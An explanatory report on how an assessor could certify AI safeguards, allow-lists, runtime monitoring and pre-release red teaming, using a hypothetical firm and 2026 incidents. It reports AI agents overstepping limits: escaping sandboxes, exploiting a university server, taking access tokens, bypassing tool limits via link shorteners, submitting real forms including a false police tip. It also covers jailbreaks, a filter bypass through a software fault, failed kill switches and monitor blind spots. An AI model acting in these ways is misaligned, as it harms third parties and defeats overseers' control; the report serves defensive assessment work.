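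These complaints don't disprove the 5% figure, since a filter can meet an average and still be nearly useless to an immunologist.

By August, Anthropic had rewritten the biology filter's rules, consulted experts and updated the training data. Punto Informatico's *Fable 5* reports that the filter now blocks 85% fewer harmless queries than the first version. Requests about virology and toxicology still go to the weaker model, which *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a continued bar on work with both peaceful and harmful uses.

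To judge the improvement, an assessor would also need the original false-positive rate, because an 85% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 1.5% or from 1% to 0.15%. They would need the detection rates before and after the change too, since raising the blocking threshold would also have reduced false positives.

Anthropic had also planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing rival frontier models. After protests, it agreed to show users when this safeguard acts. Such secrecy would also defeat an outside test, because a tester couldn't tell a false alarm from an ordinary bad answer. Larkfield should log every time a safeguard acts and give the assessor those logs, even if it has a good reason not to tell the user.

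### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

In the first public test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and nobody got more than six with a similar level of detail.

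The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. Anthropic therefore trained another version, which covered chemical weapons. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of attacks with the classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points come from two different systems, so they do not show that a single filter both withstood the long attack and caused few false alarms.

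One participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the software around the classifier. That software could send up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier itself had worked, so a laboratory test of it alone would have missed the problem.

Cunningham and colleagues later compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The refusal rates they reported come from live traffic and include correct refusals.

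| System | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Requests refused | Computing cost, with the earlier system at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system with separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two such classifiers, a cheap one first | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
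| Linear probe first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic measured how often the system would refuse requests by letting the filter score a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking any. Larkfield could measure false positives on its own traffic the same way, if experts then checked a sample of the flagged requests.

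The large saving in computation is credible, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. Even if the last system were no stronger than the one before it, attackers would have had about a 50% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The systems also protected different models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

The improvement in refusal rate also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.05% is less than a seventh of the 2025 study's 0.38%, the figure they compare it with, but only about a third lower than the 0.073% they measured themselves for the earlier type of system.

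Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table either. Experts outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort, so how much a failed attack can prove depends heavily on who carried it out.

### How well safeguards hold against outside testers

AISI has broken the safeguards of every system it has tested, but doing so now takes longer. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives a 40-fold increase in effort and says safeguards improved only for certain kinds of harmful request.

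Test results depend heavily on the subject of the request. Davies (2025), who leads AISI's attack team, reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute needed about five hours to obtain help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put most of their effort into a few extreme dangers, so a certificate for the biology filter is little evidence of protection against fraud or harassment. Davies also found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, so Larkfield can't expect a more capable model to be safer.

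The results from 2026 are similar. In May, The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. In February, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of human effort become a less useful measure once attackers can automate the work.

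The research organisation FAR.AI instead estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports estimates that differ by more than a hundredfold across four models, tested under identical conditions in July 2026. Attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

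Cost is a good basis for a pass mark because it measures an attacker's strength in dollars, which buyers understand. But $14,000 is a small sum for a criminal group, and the result covers only the attacks that FAR.AI tried. According to Punto Informatico, Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cyber safeguards that same summer, which led to a temporary block on the model.

Some of AISI's most prominent recent results come from tests run with safeguards switched off. In December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes an earlier test for which it had also switched off the cyber filters. Such tests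 measure the damage that could follow if a filter failed, so they are useful for deciding how strict the filter's pass mark should be.

Zhou and colleagues found that researchers test defences on live commercial services less than half as often as they test attacks there. Results from live services also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores change from one day to the next, and cites this as evidence that companies keep adjusting their safeguards.

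### Companies rarely set a number

An assessor's work would be easier if companies stated how well their safeguards must perform. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. No company scored above 10% on setting measurable targets for its misuse safeguards. None had required, for example, that fewer than 1% of jailbreak attempts succeed.

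Some companies set targets in words rather than numbers. OpenAI scored 75% for distinguishing between resistance to jailbreaks, monitoring of use and limits on who gets access, and Anthropic scored 50%. Anthropic's target for one level of risk was that attackers with realistic resources should be "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain seriously dangerous help. Before testing that, an assessor would have to decide what probability counts as "highly unlikely" and how many successes count as consistent.

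Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI shared the best score for the safeguards themselves, which was 40%. No company offered proof that its safeguards would meet its target. Only OpenAI and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, described a process for outside verification, and both kept the right to decide whether to use it. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, so a company may test more than it has promised to, as Anthropic's experiments show.

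RAND's security guidance recommends filters for inputs and sensitive content, limits on the number of requests and restrictions on a model's network access, but sets no error rates for any of them.

Larkfield and its assessor would have to write their own pass mark. For biological weapons, it might require the filter to block at least 95% of a secret set of dangerous requests, while blocking at most 0.1% of ordinary requests and 1% of requests from working biologists. It might also require that a skilled team given $50,000 and a month finds no universal jailbreak. These numbers are examples, and someone would have to justify them by estimating the harm from the 5% of dangerous requests the filter could miss.

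### What to check in a list

An allow-list fails when an entry permits more than its author intended, or when a missing entry blocks legitimate work. A block-list fails when it omits a harmful item. The difference matters most for dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which only an allow-list blocks. Allow-lists are therefore better where the number of legitimate choices is small. Nobody could list every permissible sentence, so providers have to filter text by looking for what is forbidden.

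| What the assessor checks | Allow-list | Block-list |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Repeat a month of legitimate tasks and count the refusals | Compare the list with an independent list of dangerous items |
| Narrowness of entries | Try to use each entry for something beyond its stated purpose | Try harmless items that resemble a forbidden one |
| Who may edit | Try to add an entry without a second person's approval | Try to remove an entry without approval |
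| Age of entries | Ask whether each entry is still needed and still refers to the same site, tool or person | Measure how long new dangers take to reach the list |
| List service down | Disconnect it and confirm that the system refuses everything | Disconnect it and confirm that the system uses a recent saved copy or refuses everything |

The outage test is especially important for block-lists, because a program that receives an empty block-list seems to work normally, and nobody may notice that the protection has gone. An empty allow-list is easier to notice because the program refuses every request, and customers complain within minutes. The assessor should also test a slow connection and a partly loaded list.

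### Websites and tools for AI agents

Larkfield's agent needs to read prices on a supplier's website. If the supplier keeps its price list on a file-sharing service, an employee might add the whole service to the allow-list. The agent could then upload a customer's files there. A narrower entry would name the supplier's folder and permit only reading. For each entry, the assessor should compare everything the agent can do through it with the reason staff gave for adding it.

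In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary incident-handling practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies call for a strict network allow-list and a monitored gateway for all permitted access. Before restarting agents after an incident, staff should check that the allow-list, monitors and shutdown mechanisms all work. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that companies should expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes.

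During a cyber test, AISI gave agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a few runs, the agents acted against real people outside the task. AISI then paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it has since tightened internet access and begun to monitor the tests as they run.

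OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, after its models escaped a sandbox in July 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* says OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or escape other boundaries. Larkfield could test its allow-list the same way, on a copy of the permission system with no connection to real websites. The result would hold only until a more capable model arrived, so each new model should repeat the attack before entering service.

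Larkfield can't copy OpenAI's complete ban on internet access because its customers pay for an agent that uses websites. The assessor also has to measure how often the allow-list blocks ordinary work. If this happens every day, employees will be under pressure to add broad entries to the list.

### Vetted users

A provider can also keep an allow-list of people who may use riskier capabilities. OpenAI started one in February 2026 through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) describes how OpenAI extended the programme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Approved users face fewer refusals in security work, and those in the highest tiers can use a special model.

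In November, OpenAI set stricter conditions for access to GPT-6 Cyber, which finds software flaws and writes programs to exploit them. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, companies must prove their identity, accept limits on their work and use managed devices. Individual researchers need an invitation, a check that they are real and present, a legal declaration and a physical security key. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that API requests must come from approved networks by default, and that OpenAI also checks whether the model's behaviour matches what the user is allowed to do.

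Assessors could test such a scheme at Larkfield by applying for access under invented identities, with the consent of a few senior managers. They would also use an approved account from an unapproved network, try to log in without the security key, and ask for work outside the account's permission. They would check how soon an approved user loses access after changing jobs.

Mistakes in vetting last longer than mistakes by a filter. Suppose 100 impostors apply and Larkfield rejects 95 of them. The remaining five can send dangerous requests every day until someone notices. A 95% detection rate might be acceptable for filtering single requests, but it would be poor for vetting people unless Larkfield also monitored approved users.

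Providers can't always monitor how customers use their models. OpenAI may limit its more permissive models where it can't see how people use them, for example when it has agreed to keep no data or when customers reach the model through another company's platform. A certificate shouldn't claim that approved users stay within their permission where the provider can't check.

Vetting can also exclude qualified people. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some security researchers say that the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use freely available models without safeguards. The assessor should measure how many qualified applicants Larkfield turns away, how long the others wait, and how often Larkfield still refuses their legitimate requests.

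### Forbidden content

A fixed block-list works well for things with exact names, such as the chemicals on an official control list. The assessor can have a program compare the block-list with the official list and report every missing item. It is harder to assess what else the block-list stops. Matching on a chemical's name would also block safety instructions, news reports and a student's homework, because the list has no information about a person's purpose. Providers therefore use classifiers to judge meaning, and can keep block-lists for the few items that nobody needs to discuss in detail.

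Fable 5's biology filter is a compromise between the two. It is a classifier, but it sends whole subjects such as virology and toxicology to a weaker model, even if the user is developing a medicine. A broad rule like this is easier to test than a judgement about each user's intentions, and harder to get around with a persuasive lie. It also restricts legitimate researchers, so the assessor should report their refusal rate separately.

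Developers can also remove forbidden material before training, so that the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this was effective and selective for protein models whose weights anyone can download. However, further training might undo the effect.

A block-list in a live service is easier to change, since staff can add an item without retraining anything. Larkfield could promise to add items within a day of learning about a new danger. To test this, the assessor would report an invented forbidden item through Larkfield's normal channel and measure how long the live service takes to refuse it.

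## How would an assessor check runtime monitoring?

An assessor would check five stages separately: whether Larkfield records what its models do, whether software notices dangerous behaviour, whether a person judges each alert correctly, whether staff stop the model in time, and whether they tell the people affected. A good result at one stage can't make up for a bad one at another.

| Stage | What Larkfield could promise | How the assessor tests it |
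|---|---|---|
| Recording | The log contains at least 99.9% of model activity, and nobody can alter an entry unnoticed | Compare the log with a separate count; try to change an entry with an administrator's account |
| Detection | At least 90% of planted events raise an alert within 15 minutes | Plant harmless events and count the alerts |
| Human review | A trained person opens every serious alert within 10 minutes, day or night | Plant events overnight and at weekends |
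| Response | The model's output stops within 60 seconds of a decision to stop it | Stop a harmless job and time its last output |
| Reporting | Larkfield tells affected outsiders within three days of discovering an incident | Compare the incident log with the messages sent |

These numbers are examples, but OpenAI has published some actual targets. In August 2026 it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If the alert was for a likely violation of a critical security boundary, its teams were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. The monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered. An assessor can test targets like these, unlike a promise of "continuous monitoring".

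### Finding what the log leaves out

A log can't show which activity is missing from it, so the assessor needs a second count from another source. Suppose Larkfield's servers count 10 million answered requests in a week and the log contains 9.94 million. If a brief outage lost the other 60,000 at random, the gap is probably harmless. If they all came from one research team's agents, nobody was monitoring that team. Something similar has happened at Anthropic, whose August report covers an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026).

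Someone could also change the log afterwards. A hash chain makes this visible. Each new entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes entry 500, it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 501. An administrator could recalculate every later hash to hide the change, so Larkfield sends the latest hash to the assessor every hour. The assessor can later recalculate the chain and compare it with the hashes it received.

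The hash chain protects a log entry only once the assessor holds a hash that depends on it. The chain also doesn't reveal events that the software never logged, so the assessor still needs the second count.

### Testing with planted events

Serious incidents are too rare for an assessor to measure how often monitoring detects them, so the assessor plants harmless test incidents. One or two senior managers know about the test, but the monitoring staff don't. An agent might open a file of invented passwords, try to contact a forbidden address that the assessor owns, or submit a form on a dummy website. The assessor keeps a private list of the events and their exact times.

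If the assessor plants 60 events and the monitor detects 57, the observed rate is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 86% to 99%. A monitor with a true detection rate of 88% could have produced this result, so it doesn't establish the 90% that Larkfield promised. If the monitor detected 570 of 600 events, the interval would narrow to about 93% to 97%, and the result would support the promise for events of this kind.

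A monitor can also miss one kind of event more often than its overall rate suggests. If the 60 events included 20 of each of three kinds, and all three misses were of one kind, the monitor caught only 85% of that kind. With only 20 events, the interval for that rate runs from about 62% to 97%.

The assessor can use the same events to test the later stages. Suppose reviewers judge 54 of the 57 alerts correctly, and staff stop 51 of those cases in time. Larkfield has handled 85% of the events properly, although its monitor flagged 95%. The assessor should run this test in an ordinary week, because reviewers normally have to find the real cases among many false alarms.

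An average detection time leaves out the worst failures, because an event that nobody noticed has no detection time. Larkfield should instead promise to detect a set share of all planted events within 15 minutes, so that every missed event counts as a failure.

Planted events are probably easier to notice than real ones. The assessor who invents them is likely to think of the same dangers as the people who built the monitor. A planted event is often one clear violation, whereas a real incident may develop over hours of mostly ordinary work. If a model takes part in the test, it may also recognise the situation as artificial. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem in the company's own tests. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found newer models can be harder to monitor, so a detection rate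 measured on one model shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next.

Random checks of real activity help with this problem. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a first screening layer that looks for warning signs in a model's internal activity. OpenAI sends a random 5% of what this layer passes for further review. If Larkfield did the same and found three real problems in the 5%, it could estimate that the first layer had missed about 60 in total. With so few found, the true number could be from about 12 to 175. The estimate also leaves out anything the second review missed.

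OpenAI skips this first layer for its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards for their actions, and for its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. An AI reviewer examines both directly. The 5% sample can't be used to estimate missed cases in either, so an assessor would have to examine a random sample of what the reviewer had passed.

A company can also test its monitoring by replaying old incidents. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks. In a replay of the Hugging Face incident, the new system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

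A replay tests the monitor on real behaviour. But OpenAI built the expanded monitor after that incident, so the result is weak evidence of how it would handle incidents its engineers haven't seen. The replay also can't show whether anyone would have acted on the alert. An assessor could get better evidence by replaying incidents from another provider.

### Anthropic's report on unintended actions

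Anthropic had an incident in which monitoring failed for more than two months. On 9 October 2026 it published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report on what Claude models had done on real websites, some of them run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives the individual cases, which fall into four groups:

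- Claude Mythos Preview met an error in a university's public analysis tool. It found a flaw in a script on the university's server and used it to run commands there and complete its calculations.
- Some models submitted real forms. An unreleased research model sent a government form after its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop before the final step, but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page.
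- Claude Mythos 5 twice reached public data that normally costs money. In a test, it took working access tokens from a file that a local government's map sends to browsers. In the other case, a company researcher was using the model for work, and it used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to query the database without paying.
- Several models used link-shortening services to get around length limits on their web tools. Anthropic had set the limits to block attacks such as injected instructions.

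*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic called most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given. The New York Times, citing anonymous sources, added that Anthropic's agents had sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. The department didn't process them, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*.

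The best-documented case began at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the page's tip form, leaving the name and contact fields blank. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

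The tip went to spam, so no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the police department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said that the incidents in its report had minimal real-world impact. The tip's limited impact was partly luck, because the police system, rather than Anthropic's own controls, kept it from investigators.

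The first failure came before any monitoring. Anthropic instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms, and no technical control stopped the model from doing so.

Recording worked, because Anthropic was able to find Claude's false homicide tip to Philadelphia police in a retrospective review of a larger set of records, as volny.centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii* (2026) reports. Detection failed, because 72 days passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip. Reporting took another nine days, which is slow, but detection accounted for almost nine-tenths of the delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that after finding the tip, Anthropic ended the automated test and added a further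 validation step.

Anthropic had been searching for stray actions during most of those 72 days. On 23 July, five days after the tip, it began reviewing transcripts of cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Those tests had run without the monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse of its released models.

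The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic came across that set in August while preparing transcripts for METR, and found a fourth case in it, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026), the search found nothing else of similar or worse severity.

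The police tip came to light 19 days later. Either the wide search had left out that test, or it had included the test and the reviewer had treated the tip as less serious than a break-in. An assessor would need to find out which. If the search had left out the test, Anthropic could fix the gap by adding the missing records. If the reviewer had discounted the tip, the reviewer was looking for break-ins and needed instructions to look for other harm as well.

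A certificate for Anthropic's public products wouldn't have covered this test. A useful certificate would have had to cover every model with live internet access, including small, older models in routine tests. It would also have had to require an alert for any form sent to an unapproved website, detection within perhaps 24 hours, and a report to the form's recipient within three days of discovery. A company that met those deadlines would have told the police by 22 July. An assessor could have exposed the gap in advance by placing a dummy form among the pages in the test.

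Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. UA.News reports that new tools blocked all the described actions when Anthropic repeated the tests. As with OpenAI's replay, a better test would use cases that the developers didn't know about.

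### What OpenAI changed, and what an outsider could verify

At OpenAI, a different stage failed, which was shutting the model down. On 20 September 2026, a model in training used a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that translates web addresses, to reach the internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is better evidence than a replay because the incident was real and unplanned. But TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch then failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

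That November, OpenAI set out measures in *Managing frontier AI risk* that address both the escape and the failed stop. Frontier training is now cut off from the live internet, and models use a stored copy of the web instead. But TechCentral.ie notes in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that complete isolation isn't yet feasible, because some monitoring and testing needs outside connections.

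OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes continual attacks on these barriers, in which the company's strongest models escaped hardened virtual machines and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI kept a few connections for uses such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the attacking models found vulnerabilities in almost every one of those services. OpenAI then installed patches and tightened its network restrictions. An assessor should count these findings in OpenAI's favour, because a long series of attacks that found nothing would be harder to believe.

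OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping models across the company's research work. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains the steps. Each research job receives an identification number. Whenever a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. A person or a monitor can stop the job by cancelling its number, and the software then rejects all later requests from that job. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access to the models.

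Output can continue for at most 35 seconds after an instruction to stop, because permissions are stored temporarily, which reduces the number of checks. The job's other software may keep running, so an assessor should also check whether programs the model already started can still do damage.

Most of the delay in a real incident comes before the 35-second shutdown. OpenAI is moving towards checking its frontier training runs at least every 30 minutes. If its August targets still apply, an alert may take another 30 minutes, and staff have 30 more to decide. A model could therefore act for about an hour and a half before the shutdown begins. The system automatically stops a training job that reaches the internet, however, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

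An outsider can verify little of this from public information. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results for the halt and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many stops were false alarms. An assessor with access to the systems could check some measures much more easily than others.

| OpenAI's measure | What an assessor with access could verify | What would remain uncertain |
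|---|---|---|
| Halt within 35 seconds | Stop harmless jobs at busy times and time the last output; switch off Control Room on a test system | Whether every research job goes through Control Room |
| No live internet in training | Inspect the network settings and try to connect from inside | Unknown flaws in the remaining connections, and later changes |
| Continual attacks on containment | Read the results, check the repairs and run separate attacks | What a more capable model could find |
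| Monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools | Compare the monitor's records with the servers' own counts; plant events | Activity on servers missing from the company's inventory |

The halt is the easiest requirement to certify, because an assessor could check most of it with a few dozen timed trials. The ban on internet access takes more work to certify, because a single forgotten connection would violate it.

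OpenAI has agreed to let four outside organisations examine parts of its work, potentially including its monitoring systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess monitoring of the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will receive records of flagged behaviour and interventions, and may assess whether existing safeguards would detect a model that secretly worked against its developers. These assessments have no pass mark, but they could show which of the tests in the table are practical.

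An assessor would also need the company's internal incident log to check its reporting. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour, while California's attorney general alleges there were 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The two figures may cover different kinds of events. With the log, the assessor could compare every entry with what the company told outsiders and ask why it had left any out.

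### Staff, customers and privacy

Larkfield's own employees may need closer monitoring than its customers do because they use unreleased models, often with fewer restrictions. At OpenAI, staff can give models access to Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes internal use in the scope of an audit because a model can cause harm even if no customer uses it.

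Internal use can also reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff made limited use of a model built for long tasks. The company saw new kinds of failure, paused access and added monitoring that follows a whole task. Larkfield's assessor should therefore plant some events in which each step looks harmless but the steps together are a violation.

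OpenAI says it monitors frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. To certify the monitoring, an assessor would need a list of the settings that aren't monitored and the reason for each exception.

Monitoring also requires software, and sometimes people, to read private conversations. Larkfield can limit this by showing reviewers only the part that caused the alert and recording who opened it. The assessor needs to see even less, because the planted events contain no customer data. For more sensitive material, *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests letting a few auditors read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or giving them an AI-written summary. A summary is a poor basis for judging a missed alert, because it may leave out the detail the monitor overlooked.

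The conflict is greatest under a zero-retention contract, in which a provider promises not to store a customer's requests or the model's answers. Larkfield can still examine each exchange as it happens and block it. But a reviewer who opens an alert later has no conversation to read, and nobody can search old conversations for a danger discovered afterwards. Anthropic found the police tip only because it had kept the transcript.

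Larkfield could ask these customers to let it keep flagged exchanges for a few days. But most flags are false alarms, so Larkfield would mainly be storing innocent conversations, and a hospital or law firm may reasonably refuse. If they refuse, the certificate should state what share of traffic comes under zero-retention contracts and, for that share, claim only immediate detection and blocking.

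The assessor can test this without reading anyone's data by opening a zero-retention account and planting events in it, with a distinctive invented phrase in each request. A day later, the assessor would search Larkfield's logs, backups and review queues for those phrases. Finding one would mean Larkfield had broken its promise to the customer, even if the monitoring had worked perfectly.

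## What can red teaming before release prove?

Red teaming before release can prove that a system can be broken and show how much effort it took, but it can't prove that the system is unbreakable. If the testers fail, attackers with similar skill, access and time would probably also fail against the same version. The strength of this evidence depends on how carefully the assessor planned the exercise.

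### One exercise at Larkfield

Larkfield wants a certificate for the filter that stops its model from helping with biological weapons. Under the agreed standard, the filter passes if a skilled team with $50,000 and a month finds no universal jailbreak. The assessor has to settle eight matters before the test starts.

| Matter | Decision at Larkfield | Risk if nobody decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | An outsider with a biology degree, some programming skill and no help from staff | Readers assume that the result also covers thieves and dishonest employees |
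| System version | The version due for release, with fingerprints of its weights, prompts, filters and settings | Customers receive a system that nobody attacked |
| Access | Ordinary paid accounts, plus the filter's written rules and its score for each answer | A month of guessing says little about attackers who have years |
| Testers' skill | Three people who have broken similar filters, and a biologist to judge the answers | Beginners fail, and Larkfield presents this as strength |
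| Budget | 400 hours and $50,000, including computing | Nobody can compare the result with another test |
| Success criterion | One method obtains answers to six of ten secret questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers | The two sides argue afterwards about whether a vague answer counts |
| Stopping rule | The testers use all 400 hours, even after a success | Larkfield ends the test while the result looks good |
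| Repair and retest | A second team gets 400 hours on the repaired version | The certificate covers a repair that nobody attacked |

Test results also depend on the account used. OpenAI makes its models refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Testers who send hundreds of dangerous requests from one account may soon face stricter rules than an attacker who keeps opening new accounts. The assessor should therefore use fresh accounts and record which rules applied to each attempt.

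Suppose the first team finds a universal jailbreak after 130 hours, and Larkfield retrains the filter. The second team starts with variations on that jailbreak, because the retrained filter may block only the exact version in the report. It then spends its remaining hours on new ideas. Meanwhile, the assessor repeats the test with harmless requests, because the easiest way to fix the filter is to make it block more of everything.

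If the second team fails to break the repaired filter, the final report should give both results. It would be true that the repaired filter withstood 400 hours, but readers should also know that the previous version lasted 130. They can't count on learning this today because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use confidential information. Larkfield's contract with the testers should settle the terms of publication before the first attempt.

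A stopping rule can depend on the results instead of a fixed number of hours. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which continues an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and ends it where they are precise or stable enough. This saves money, and the provider still can't pick a convenient moment to stop.

### A bare model, a guarded model and a company

Red teams can attack three different targets, and each answers its own question:

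- **The bare model, with its safeguards switched off.** What could it do for an attacker if nothing held it back?
- **The model with its safeguards on.** How hard is it for a customer to get that help?
- **The whole company.** Could an attacker avoid the safeguards altogether, by stealing the model's weights, changing the filter or taking over an employee's account?

The three results can differ widely. For example, Larkfield's model might be highly dangerous without its filter and very hard to misuse with it, while its weights are stored on a poorly protected server.

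Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is an outside company's test of what a model can do. In one part, models had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on challenges graded easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top grade, "elite". Grades like these show roughly where a model's ability ends, which a single pass or fail can't do. But GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the grades were a poor guide to how difficult it would find them. An assessor should check whether grades match the difficulty models actually have before basing a pass mark on them.

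OpenAI has also tested how well the models themselves refuse. On its set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. These rates are useful for comparing versions, but they don't measure an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker can keep the requests that work and drop the rest. They also cover only one safeguard, since OpenAI monitors accounts as well.

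Public evidence from red teaming is scarcest for whole AI companies. The closest thing to a company-wide test is METR's red teaming of Anthropic's internal monitoring, which covered only part of one control system.

### What 300 failed attempts show

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 300 independent attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. If 300 attempts all fail, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, when every attempt fails, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is three divided by the number of attempts.

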